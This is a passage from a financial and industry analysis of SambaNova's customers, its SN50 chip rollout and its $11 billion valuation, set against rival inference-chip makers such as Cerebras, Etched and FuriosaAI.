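| Planned | November 2026 | Supermicro | 10,000 SN50s "initially" | None |

### Systems already running

Many of SambaNova's early customers were research laboratories. SambaNova's list of press releases mentions four American national laboratories (Argonne, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge) and RIKEN in Japan, along with a few companies such as the Hungarian bank OTP.

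The list doesn't show which of these systems are still in use. It includes two telecoms companies outside the United States, SoftBank Corp. and Saudi Arabia's stc. But Abhi Ingle, SambaNova's product and strategy chief, said in July that the company had one such customer, according to Fierce Network's *SambaNova targets AI inference boom with chips built for existing data centers*. He may not have been counting precisely, or one of the deals may have lapsed.

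More recent buyers are mostly regional cloud companies, which sell inference to businesses and governments that want to keep their data in their own country. Sacra lists SCX in Australia, Infercom in Germany and Argyll in the UK, which all use a hardware and software package that SambaNova aims to get running in about 90 days. The French cloud company OVHcloud chose SambaNova's chips for the premium versions of its inference service. None of the four has published how many racks it has, and each will presumably buy more only if its customers use the ones it already has.

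In March the chip analysts at XPU.pub wrote that SambaNova had "limited customer traction" and must be testing its investors' patience. SambaNova's largest deal to date came three months later.

### The $3.5 billion commitment

On 3 June Vista Equity Partners (2026) launched Vector Core Compute, "backed by a $3.5 billion compute commitment to SambaNova". The company is a joint venture between Vista and Cambium Capital, according to *Kirkland Advises Vista Equity Partners on Launch of Vector Core Compute* (2026), a notice from Vista's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The two investors had led SambaNova's Series E just over three months earlier.

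The first site, in Los Angeles, was running at the launch and used SN40Ls for decode. Sites in Chicago, Seattle and Phoenix were in development, and Vector Core Compute plans to reach more than 50 American metropolitan areas. Liang called it the largest commercial deployment of SambaNova's technology so far.

It is hard to tell how firm the commitment is because Vista did not disclose how many years it covers, whether Vector Core Compute can cancel, who pays if the new company can't, or how much of the money is for hardware rather than services. Spread over five years, the commitment would come to $700 million a year. Vector Core Compute has one site and is unlikely to earn that much soon, so it will probably need loans or more money from its owners. Vista manages over $110 billion but hasn't said how much of its own money is behind the commitment.

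The deal is also partly circular. Vista and Cambium own shares in SambaNova, and their joint venture's spending will become SambaNova's revenue, which raises the value of those shares. They therefore have a reason to buy from SambaNova even if another supplier's chips would suit Vector Core Compute slightly better. Other customers also have investment ties to SambaNova. Saudi First Data, which XPU.pub names as an earlier customer, invested in the Series E, and a fund run by SoftBank Corp.'s parent led the 2021 round.

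The demand could still be real. Vector Core Compute's first customer is Together AI, a cloud company that says it processes 400 trillion tokens a month but has not disclosed how much capacity it will take. Vista has also arranged early access for its more than 90 portfolio companies. If these customers fill the racks, it matters little who financed the racks. If they don't, Vista and Cambium could lose money on both the joint venture and their SambaNova shares, which gives them a reason to be careful.

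The commitment may also help explain the jump in SambaNova's valuation between February and late June. Vista announced it three weeks before the first reports of the $10 billion figure, and no other deal from those months has a published value. General Atlantic would almost certainly have examined the contract before agreeing to the July price. Investors' enthusiasm for AI chips is still a good explanation for the rise, but SambaNova also had a much larger order book than in February.

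### The only public clue to the price of a rack

The Texas centre's purchase gives a rough idea of what SambaNova charges, though it is a thousandth of the size of Vector Core Compute's commitment. SambaNova (2026) announced on 16 November that the centre would triple the size of its system by adding racks. A $5 million award from the US National Science Foundation supports the expansion, and $3.5 million of that is for the AI hardware.

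SambaNova did not give the number of racks. Tripling a system means adding twice what is already there, so a centre with one rack would buy two more at $1.75 million each, and a centre with two would buy four at $875,000 each. With 16 chips to a rack, that is about $109,000 or $55,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the rack.

The highest price that fits the announcement is therefore about $1.75 million a rack, provided the $3.5 million covers all the new hardware. Commercial customers may pay more, since universities often get discounts. SambaNova didn't specify which generation of chip the centre is buying, so the price may be for the SN40L. The company advertises a six-month payback to cloud companies. At $1.75 million a rack and MiniMax's price of $2.40 per million output tokens, that would require about 116 users per rack, each continuously receiving 400 tokens a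 second.

### JPMorgan Chase and SoftBank

JPMorgan Chase is the best-known company to choose SambaNova, though it may not have bought much yet. In the July funding announcement, SambaNova said the bank was deploying both the SN40L and the SN50 in its own data centres. The bank's infrastructure chief, Darrin Alves, was more cautious, saying he was "looking forward to testing its speed and security". If the bank is still testing, it could end up buying hundreds of racks or only a few.

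SoftBank Corp.'s plans for the SN50 sound firmer. Its executive Hironobu Tamba spoke of "standardising on SN50", according to Verdict, and the chips will go first into SoftBank's new AI data centres in Japan, to serve customers across Asia and the Pacific. SoftBank has used SambaNova's older systems, so it knows the technology better than a new customer would. But it has not published an order size, and in February Bloomberg said only that customers such as SoftBank were preparing to use the chip.

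### Oracle and Supermicro

The autumn's two announcements involve much larger companies and weaker promises. On 27 October SambaNova (2026) said that Oracle planned to put SN50 racks in its data centres and offer the capacity to companies that build AI models. The release gives no quantity, price or date. It ends with a disclaimer that the plan "is not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". This means Oracle has promised nothing, though it routinely attaches similar wording to announcements of future products, so the disclaimer isn't a sign of unusual doubt.

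It is also unclear whether Oracle will buy the racks. The release says Oracle plans to "host" them, which could also mean that SambaNova or an outside financier owns the hardware and shares the income. If SambaNova owns it, the deal would use up cash at first.

SambaNova (2026) announced the Supermicro agreement on 3 November. Supermicro will build, sell and support systems that combine SN50s with Nvidia GPUs, "initially planning for 10,000 SN50 RDU chips". At 16 chips and an average of 20 kW per rack, the plan works out as:

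10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 racks

625 × 20 kW = 12.5 MW

At the maximum draw of 30 kW per rack, the total would be almost 19 MW. Neither figure includes cooling or the GPUs that handle prefill. The system SambaNova demonstrated in July had four GPUs for each rack of SN50s. At that ratio, the plan would need another 2,500 GPUs. Supermicro hasn't disclosed the ratio it will use.

A sale of 625 racks would be very large for a company of SambaNova's size, worth up to $1.1 billion at the highest price implied by the Texas purchase. It would be small for the industry, where companies such as Oracle build data centres that draw a gigawatt, 80 times as much power as the racks would use.

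The companies have not disclosed a price, a purchase commitment or delivery dates. Nexithon Technologies calls the 10,000 chips a channel plan rather than a purchase order, which is fair because Supermicro is a reseller and will need to find customers for them. Supermicro already sells Nvidia's racks, so it can offer SambaNova's chips without depending on them. SambaNova gains a sales force and on-site support that it would otherwise have to build. The companies plan to sell to neoclouds and government-backed clouds first and to other businesses later.

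### What is known about revenue

SambaNova's revenue is not public. In February the company claimed "record bookings and revenue" for 2025 without giving figures. (Bookings are the value of contracts signed in a period, which becomes revenue as the company delivers on them.) No credible press report had given a figure by early December 2026, and Sacra's detailed profile of the company's funding and business model doesn't include an estimate.

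The record is hard to interpret without figures for earlier years. If SambaNova's previous sales were mostly laboratory systems of a few million dollars each, one medium-sized contract could have set a new high. Its fundraising also stalled that year, so the growth evidently did not impress investors.

Bookings for 2026 will probably look far better, because a binding $3.5 billion contract would count in full in the year it is signed. SambaNova would record the revenue only as it delivers. If the company lists its shares in the United States in 2027, its prospectus will have to show revenue for past years and disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of it. Those disclosures should show how much SambaNova depends on Vector Core Compute.

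Ingle's account suggests that sales to ordinary businesses are still at an early stage. He told Fierce Network that companies built around AI were adopting the technology first, while other businesses were only now moving from trials to regular use. He expects most of them to split their work between the cloud and their own data centres, and said of that shift, "I think that curve is starting." In the same interview he described demand for SambaNova's chips as "extremely strong". The list of customers suggests that most current demand comes from cloud companies, which would explain how both statements can be true. If so, much of the demand depends on cloud companies buying racks in the hope that businesses will rent them.

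### What the new money has to pay for

Ingle said SambaNova would use the $1 billion to secure the supplies needed to make its chips at scale, to develop its next two chips, and to work with customers on installations.

Supplies come first because a chip company pays its manufacturers months before customers pay for the finished racks. Suppose a rack costs SambaNova half its selling price to make, and the company pays its suppliers six months before it gets paid. If Vector Core Compute spread its $3.5 billion over five years, SambaNova would spend $350 million a year making equipment that sells for $700 million, and about $175 million would be tied up at any time. If Vector Core Compute wanted everything within one year, $875 million would be tied up, nearly the whole July round. Customer deposits would reduce that amount, and SambaNova may well have negotiated some.

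Memory is probably harder to obtain than the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactures the SN50. Each SN50 has two dies of about the largest printable size, and a standard silicon wafer has room for roughly 60 such dies. Supermicro's 10,000 chips would therefore need about 330 wafers, or perhaps twice that after discarding faulty dies, which is a small order for TSMC.

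The same chips would need 640 terabytes of HBM and up to 20,000 terabytes of DDR. ServerNews' *SambaNova представила ИИ-ускоритель SN50 и объявила о расширении партнёрства с Intel* suggested in February that the SN50's older HBM and adjustable amount of DDR would help during the memory shortage. With the smallest option of 256 GB per chip, 10,000 chips would need about 2,600 terabytes of DDR, but customers would have less room for extra models and saved prompts.

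Production of the older HBM is winding down, so SambaNova may have to buy several years' supply at once, before it knows how many SN50s it can sell. Ingle said the company's connections with Intel and other investors were helping it secure parts, but he gave no quantities.

SambaNova's own cloud also needs hardware. SambaNova receives the full price of a rack it sells within months, but earns money from a rack in its cloud only as customers use it. According to Verdict, part of February's $350 million was for expanding the cloud. In the July announcement, SambaNova promised to "expand capacity" but didn't specify whether it meant cloud capacity or manufacturing. If it still treats its cloud mainly as marketing, as XPU.pub wrote in March, most of the new money will probably go elsewhere.

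SambaNova's next chips, the SN60 and SN70, are expected to be faster and more efficient. The company has to pay engineers for years before either chip brings in revenue, and it has not given a budget or release date for them. It can't delay this work for long because Nvidia keeps releasing faster chips.

### Was the SN50 shipping by December 2026?

SambaNova had working SN50s by July, when two outside firms measured their speed. That month Ingle told Fierce Network that the chip was in production and would go on sale "toward the end of this year". That fits SambaNova's promise in February to start shipping in 2026.

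One customer says it had the SN50 earlier. On 22 May General Compute (2026), a neocloud founded in 2025, announced that its production cluster was running SN40Ls and SN50s. It may have received early units, which chip companies often give to a few customers before general sales begin, or it may have named the SN50 before the chips arrived. General Compute did not say how many of each chip it had, so even if the claim is accurate, it is not evidence of volume shipments.

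Vector Core Compute opened its first site with SambaNova's 2023 chip, even though it was SambaNova's largest customer and belonged to two of SambaNova's main investors. This suggests that SN50s were still scarce in June.

The autumn announcements were also about future plans. Oracle "plans" to install SN50s, and SambaNova and Supermicro described the extra inference capacity they could deliver in 2027. Liang said in November that customers "can order" SN50s from Supermicro, but that does not mean the chips were being delivered. By early December, neither SambaNova nor SoftBank Corp., the chip's first announced customer, had reported a large delivery.

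SambaNova had therefore very probably not shipped SN50s in volume by early December 2026, though a first batch may have reached customers without an announcement. Large-scale deliveries are likely to start in 2027, and most of the revenue needed to justify July's $11 billion valuation has to come from the SN50.

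## Does $11 billion make sense beside the prices of rival chip companies?

SambaNova's $11 billion valuation was in line with what investors were paying for similar companies in July 2026. Etched, another inference-chip startup, raised money at a $10.3 billion valuation that month, while customers were still testing its first systems. Cerebras, which Sacra considers SambaNova's closest competitor, had a market value of about $43 billion on the day SambaNova announced its round. By the end of November, Cerebras' share price had halved, and the same comparison would have supported a much lower valuation for SambaNova.

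| Date | Company | Event | Price | Published revenue or orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Groq | Licensed its technology to Nvidia | About $20 billion (reported) | – |
| May 2026 | Cerebras | Stock market listing at $185 a share | $39.8 billion, or $56 billion with options and warrants | 2025 revenue of $510 million |
| July 2026 | SambaNova | Series F, $1 billion raised | $11 billion | $3.5 billion commitment from one customer |
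| July 2026 | Etched | $300 million raised | $10.3 billion | Over $1 billion of orders, according to Etched |
| October 2026 | FuriosaAI | Series D, $620 million raised | About $2.9 billion | 20,000 chips planned for 2026, no revenue given |
| 30 November 2026 | Cerebras | Market value at the close | $24.2 billion | 2026 revenue forecast of $940–960 million, $26.1 billion of orders |

### What the rivals' prices measure

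The Groq figure is the highest price for a private company in the table and the least comparable to SambaNova's valuation. Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology and hired its founder, its president and other staff, while Groq stayed independent and kept its cloud service. CNBC reported at the time that the price was about $20 billion. The technology was worth more to Nvidia than to a financial investor because Nvidia could put it into its own product and offer it to its existing customers.

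In the same month, Intel was discussing buying all of SambaNova for about a twelfth of that amount. Those talks had stalled by late January, perhaps because the Groq deal persuaded SambaNova's directors that the price was too low. If so, new investors took longer to agree, since the February Series E still valued the company at only about $2 billion.

Cerebras's valuation at its listing depends on which shares are counted. Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* multiplied $185 by the 215 million existing shares, which gives about $40 billion. The Information reached $56 billion by also counting stock options, share grants and warrants (rights to buy shares later). Startup valuations usually include these, so $56 billion is probably the fairer comparison with SambaNova's $11 billion.

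Cerebras shares closed their first day of trading, 14 May, at $311.07, giving the company a market value of $67 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026). The listing came between SambaNova's two funding rounds. Private investors now had a public price for a company that sells fast inference, and within six weeks SambaNova was negotiating at a valuation of about $10 billion. The listing may well explain part of the jump in SambaNova's valuation, as may the $3.5 billion commitment from Vector Core Compute in early June.

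Etched's price suggests that General Atlantic didn't pay an unusual amount for SambaNova by that month's standards. SambaNova had years of sales and a larger announced order, yet its price was only 7% higher than Etched's. But the two rounds came within weeks of each other, and if investors were overpaying for inference chip companies in July, they probably overpaid for both.

SambaNova's valuation is harder to explain beside that of FuriosaAI, a South Korean company. SambaNova was worth almost four times as much in July, though it had not shipped the SN50 in volume. FuriosaAI's chip entered mass production in January, and the company expects to make 20,000 this year and more than 40,000 in 2027. It names LG, Samsung SDS and the AI company Upstage as users and, like SambaNova, sells air-cooled hardware for existing data centres.

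The chips differ in size, which explains some of the gap. A FuriosaAI card draws 180 watts, while an SN50 accounts for 1,250 watts of its rack's average power, so 40,000 of the cards would use less electricity than the 10,000 SN50s that Supermicro is planning for. FuriosaAI has also not announced an order close to $3.5 billion, and it raised its money in late October, after Cerebras' shares had fallen a long way. The market alone did not set FuriosaAI's price, because a Korean state-backed fund supplied $280 million of the $620 million and foreign investors only $110 million.

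### How much revenue $11 billion implies

Investors often value a growing company that makes little or no profit as a multiple of its yearly revenue:

valuation = yearly revenue × multiple

SambaNova doesn't disclose its revenue, but dividing its public valuation by a similar company's ratio of market value to revenue gives the revenue that the valuation implies. Cerebras is the obvious comparison because it sells fast inference, publishes its accounts, and has publicly traded shares.

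For early July, The Motley Fool's *Why Cerebras Stock Is Skyrocketing Today* (2026) gives closing prices just under $200 on the three days up to SambaNova's announcement. Cerebras was then forecasting revenue of $855 million to $865 million for 2026, according to Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* (2026). Taking $200 a share and the middle of the forecast:

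$200 × 215 million shares ≈ $43 billion

$43 billion ÷ $860 million ≈ 50

$11 billion ÷ 50 = $220 million

SambaNova would have needed about $220 million of revenue in 2026 to be worth $11 billion on Cerebras' terms. At the close on 30 November, CNA put Cerebras' market value at $24.19 billion, and the company had by then raised its forecast to between $940 million and $960 million:

$24.19 billion ÷ $950 million ≈ 25

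$11 billion ÷ 25 ≈ $430 million (before rounding the multiple)

The revenue that SambaNova needed had almost doubled in under five months. Two adjustments make the comparison fairer. Counting Cerebras' options and warrants raises its multiple, while subtracting its cash lowers it, because part of its market value is money in the bank. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), its second-quarter report to the American securities regulator, lists $8.6 billion of cash and similar assets at the end of June and about $0.9 billion of loans.

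| How Cerebras is valued | Multiple, early July | Revenue SambaNova needs | Multiple, 30 November | Revenue SambaNova needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares only | 50 | $220 million | 25 | $430 million |
| With options, grants and warrants | 70 | $160 million | 32 | $350 million |
| Existing shares, without net cash | 41 | $240 million | 17 | $580 million |

The last row compares Cerebras with SambaNova's $10 billion pre-money valuation, since the other $1 billion is cash from the round. The row uses Cerebras' June cash for both dates, so the November multiple is too low if the company has spent much since June. The middle row assumes that the number of options and warrants hasn't changed since the listing.

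The Texas purchase implies a price of at most $1.75 million a rack. At that price, SambaNova would have to sell about 125 racks a year to bring in $220 million, or about 250 to bring in $430 million. Vector Core Compute's commitment alone would come to $700 million a year if it ran for five years. SambaNova could therefore plausibly reach $220 million or $430 million in 2027, but it is much less likely to have reached either in 2026, before the SN50 was widely available.

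If SambaNova is valued on next year's revenue, Cerebras should be too, and that comparison is less favorable to SambaNova. Cerebras said in August that it planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027, which would mean at least $2.85 billion. Its market value in November was 8.5 times that amount. To match that multiple at an $11 billion valuation, SambaNova would need about $1.3 billion of revenue in 2027. That would require collecting $700 million from Vector Core Compute and selling more than half of Supermicro's planned racks within the year, at the top of the estimated price range. This is possible, but it leaves little room for delay. Investors evidently doubt that Cerebras will triple its revenue, so a multiple of 8.5 may be too harsh a standard for SambaNova.

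Comparing valuations with signed orders leads to a similar conclusion. Cerebras had $25.4 billion in signed orders at the end of June, and its market value in early July was about 1.7 times that. By the end of November, its market value was slightly less than its order book. SambaNova's valuation was 3.1 times the $3.5 billion Vector Core Compute commitment, its only large order with a published value, and Etched's was up to ten times its claimed orders. SambaNova presumably has other orders that would lower its ratio, but outsiders don't know whether the $3.5 billion commitment is as binding as the obligations Cerebras has to report.

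None of these ratios accounts for profit. The German stock market article *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that Cerebras' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making or providing the product, was 31% for hardware and 46.9% for cloud services in the third quarter. SambaNova appears to sell mostly hardware and has published no margins. If its racks have lower gross margins than Cerebras' mix of hardware and cloud services, SambaNova should be valued at a lower multiple of revenue.

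### The investors' case

SambaNova's backers argue that demand for inference exceeds supply, so a company with a working chip can sell whatever it makes. General Atlantic's Martín Escobari made this point when he announced the investment. *SambaNova Reaches an $11B Valuation with $1B Financing* (2026), a note from the venture firm Mayfield congratulating the founders, put it more broadly: "Infrastructure is where value accrues first, and inference is where it accrues next."

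There is good evidence for the shortage of computing power. Fortune (2026), covering the Cerebras listing, quoted the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more demand than they have computing power to serve. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that the company lacked the capacity for a broad release of Ultrafast, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). OpenAI had previewed Ultrafast, a faster tier of service, in August. General Atlantic also owns shares in Anthropic, according to 董, so it may have seen the shortage from the customer's side.

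A shortage of inference doesn't guarantee that buyers will choose SambaNova, so the investors also argue that customers want an alternative to Nvidia. Hess linked the June negotiations to a search for alternatives to Nvidia's expensive GPUs. Umesh Padval of Seligman Ventures, one of the main investors, said that SambaNova was well placed to lower the cost per token, which he considers critical for businesses to adopt AI widely.

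So far, buyers have mostly chosen Nvidia. 董 relays an estimate by The Information that Nvidia's share of the inference chip market has risen in recent years, to 74%. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are also designing inference chips for their own use, which removes some of the largest potential customers. SambaNova says it only wants the premium end of the market. Liang said that Nvidia serves the broad market extremely well but that some customers still want something different. SambaNova doesn't need many of them, since $430 million would be less than 0.2% of the $250 billion a year that the AI hardware market will reach by 2030, according to a projection cited by Sacra. The large cloud companies also mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them, which doesn't help a bank that wants the hardware in its own building.

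The investors' most distinctive argument is that SambaNova's racks are air-cooled, so it can sell to older data centres that can't take the newest GPU racks. In November, SambaNova's main rival, Cerebras, was behind schedule on its OpenAI contract because data centres weren't ready. In the Supermicro announcement, SambaNova said that operators could add its racks without waiting for new buildings and keep using the GPUs they already own. This is an advantage over Cerebras and Nvidia's latest systems, but FuriosaAI has it too, and a building still needs spare electricity to run any of these machines.

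### The sceptics' case

The Next Web wrote that the roughly fivefold rise in SambaNova's valuation reflected investors' appetite as much as the company itself. Little in the chip had changed since February. The strongest defense of the increase is that earlier valuations were too low because SambaNova was short of cash, and that the Vector Core Compute commitment and Cerebras' listing then gave investors reasons to pay more. That doesn't explain why the valuation should be $11 billion, because the commitment came from SambaNova's own investors and the Cerebras listing was also a product of investors' appetite.

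Cerebras has a similar weakness, so the comparison between the two companies is fairer than it looks. Its accounts show that it has given warrants to large customers. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* (2026) reports that OpenAI, whose agreement with Cerebras is worth $20 billion, also lent it about $1 billion to help pay for the work. But OpenAI uses far more inference than Vector Core Compute and has more obvious reasons to take delivery.

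SambaNova's defenders have the weakest answer to the objection that it publishes no revenue figures. They can fairly say that private companies seldom publish accounts and that an investor leading a round this size would have seen them. General Atlantic is well known for backing growing companies but, as 董 notes, not for investing in semiconductors. It also probably holds preferred shares, which would protect it if SambaNova were sold at a low price. Its willingness to invest at an $11 billion valuation after reading the accounts is some evidence that they were encouraging, but outsiders can't tell whether revenue was nearer $50 million or $500 million. At Cerebras' July multiple of 50 times revenue, the first figure would justify a valuation of $2.5 billion and the second $25 billion.

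SambaNova also faces competition from Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX. Before 2026, customers who wanted a specialised decode chip had to look outside Nvidia. Nvidia now sells one that has run a mid-sized model several times faster than any public service, so its GPU customers can get both halves of a split system from one supplier. In SambaNova's favour, the LPX is poorly suited to very large models. SambaNova is also not trying to displace Nvidia's GPUs, and every sale of its Supermicro racks brings Nvidia a sale too. But this defence held only until 1 December, when Nvidia offered customers a better partner for the largest models.

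### What happened to Cerebras' price

Investors could trade Cerebras' shares throughout the autumn, while SambaNova's price stayed where the July round had set it. Cerebras rose about 11% on 9 July, the day after SambaNova's announcement, after making two announcements itself. In August it reported second-quarter revenue below analysts' expectations, and the shares fell almost 20% in after-hours trading. They hit a record low in early November. A better third quarter, a higher forecast and a cloud deal with Microsoft sent them up more than 17% after hours on 12 November, from $97.75 to about $115. By 30 November they were back at about $100, 46% below the listing price.

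Revenue rose in each quarter while the share price fell, the forecast for the year went up by about a tenth, and signed orders increased to $26.1 billion. But investors were paying half as much for each dollar of revenue. CNA attributed the decline to worry about the huge infrastructure spending that AI growth requires, and also mentioned American voters' opposition to data centres and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia.

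Some of these worries apply less to SambaNova. Cerebras increasingly keeps its machines and sells access to them, so, as Tom's Hardware points out, it must pay for 750 megawatts of equipment and data centre space long before it recovers the money from OpenAI. SambaNova mostly sells racks and leaves the buildings to customers. But someone still has to finance the racks and buildings, and Vector Core Compute would find it harder to raise money in a market that has turned against such spending.

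If SambaNova's value had fallen by the same percentage as Cerebras' share price between 8 July and the end of November, the company would have been worth about $5.5 billion. DefiLlama's unexplained November estimate of $6.02 billion is close to that and may use a similar adjustment. The comparison is a rough guide at best, because Cerebras' shares swing in response to news about OpenAI that has little to do with SambaNova.

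Even at its November price, Cerebras was more expensive relative to forecast earnings than larger chip companies. CNA put its share price at about 53 times the next year's forecast earnings, compared with 34 for Intel, 25 for AMD and 10 for Nvidia.

### Why Nvidia's deal with Cerebras cuts both ways

Cerebras' shares jumped about 26% on 1 December, when it announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia. The jump added more than $6 billion to its market value, over half of SambaNova's valuation, and left Cerebras valued at about 32 times its revenue. At that multiple, SambaNova would need roughly $340 million in revenue to be worth $11 billion, less than before the jump.

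The two companies will sell split inference, with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks handling prefill and Cerebras' CS-3 systems handling decode. Dynamo, an open-source Nvidia program, decides which machine handles which request. Cerebras is installing the design in its own cloud first, and said installations in customers' data centres had also begun. The companies plan to extend the design in 2027 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras' next two systems.

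SambaNova demonstrated the same division of labour in Paris in July, and Nvidia's involvement is the strongest endorsement that approach has had. Nvidia sells its own decode chip but still chose to work with an outside supplier of decode hardware, which suggests it doesn't expect the LPX to cover the whole premium market. Customers who worried about mixing chips from different companies now have less reason to, and the software that makes mixing easier should improve for everyone, since Dynamo is open source.

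Cerebras gets most of the benefit, though. Nvidia's engineers will work on its systems, and customers planning to buy Nvidia's newest racks will hear about Cerebras from Nvidia itself. SambaNova's racks with Supermicro also use Nvidia GPUs, but SambaNova has not announced any joint engineering with Nvidia. SambaNova is also less distinctive than it was. Cerebras arranged a similar combination with AMD (2026) in July and expects to bring one to Amazon's cloud in early 2027. Even Oracle, SambaNova's partner since October, agreed that month to offer Cerebras' hardware.

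The customers left for SambaNova are those whose buildings can't support a liquid-cooled GB300 rack, or who want to get more out of older GPUs. That could be a large market while new data centres are scarce, but it would shrink as operators replace their old buildings and machines.

### How investors could get their money back

Investors in a private company are normally repaid when it is sold or lists on a stock market. In November 2025, Liang was weighing a sale of SambaNova against new investment when he told Bloomberg, "Every scenario we consider is about growing our footprint, accelerating our road map." By July 2026 he was planning a 2027 listing instead. As of early December 2026, SambaNova had announced neither a filing nor a sale. Companies can submit a draft prospectus to the American regulator in private, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence of whether the plan is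 on schedule.

Cerebras first filed to go public in 2024, but withdrew after the American government's scrutiny of its relationship with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, delayed the listing. G42 had supplied 85% of Cerebras' revenue that year, according to Fortune. Cerebras filed again in April 2026 and listed about a month later. SambaNova could face similar scrutiny over its dependence on Vector Core Compute, and perhaps over the Qatar Investment Authority's stake, though a passive holding by a sovereign fund usually attracts less attention than a dominant foreign customer.

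Early investors may not be able to profit from a successful first day of trading, because existing shareholders often have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell. Cerebras's share price reached $311 in May, but a shareholder under such a restriction couldn't have sold until mid-November, when the price was about $100.

A buyer would need a strong reason to own SambaNova's chip to pay more than $11 billion for the company. Nvidia has Groq's technology and now works with Cerebras, and AMD works with Cerebras too. Intel knows SambaNova best, but it would pay about seven times the price it discussed in 2025, and some of the money would go to funds linked to its own chief executive. Qualcomm has shown interest in inference companies through its roughly $4 billion move to buy Modular, which makes AI software. SoftBank is already a customer and an investor. No bid from any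 of these companies had been reported by early December.

If the July investors hold standard preferred shares, they would rather see SambaNova sold than listed at a low price. Suppose the company is worth $5.5 billion, the value implied by the fall in Cerebras' shares. In a sale, the investors could claim their $1 billion back, but in a listing they would normally lose that right and hold an eleventh of the company, worth $500 million. If the market in 2027 looks as it did in November 2026, they would have good reason to press for a delay or a buyer, unless SambaNova promised them compensation for a low listing price.
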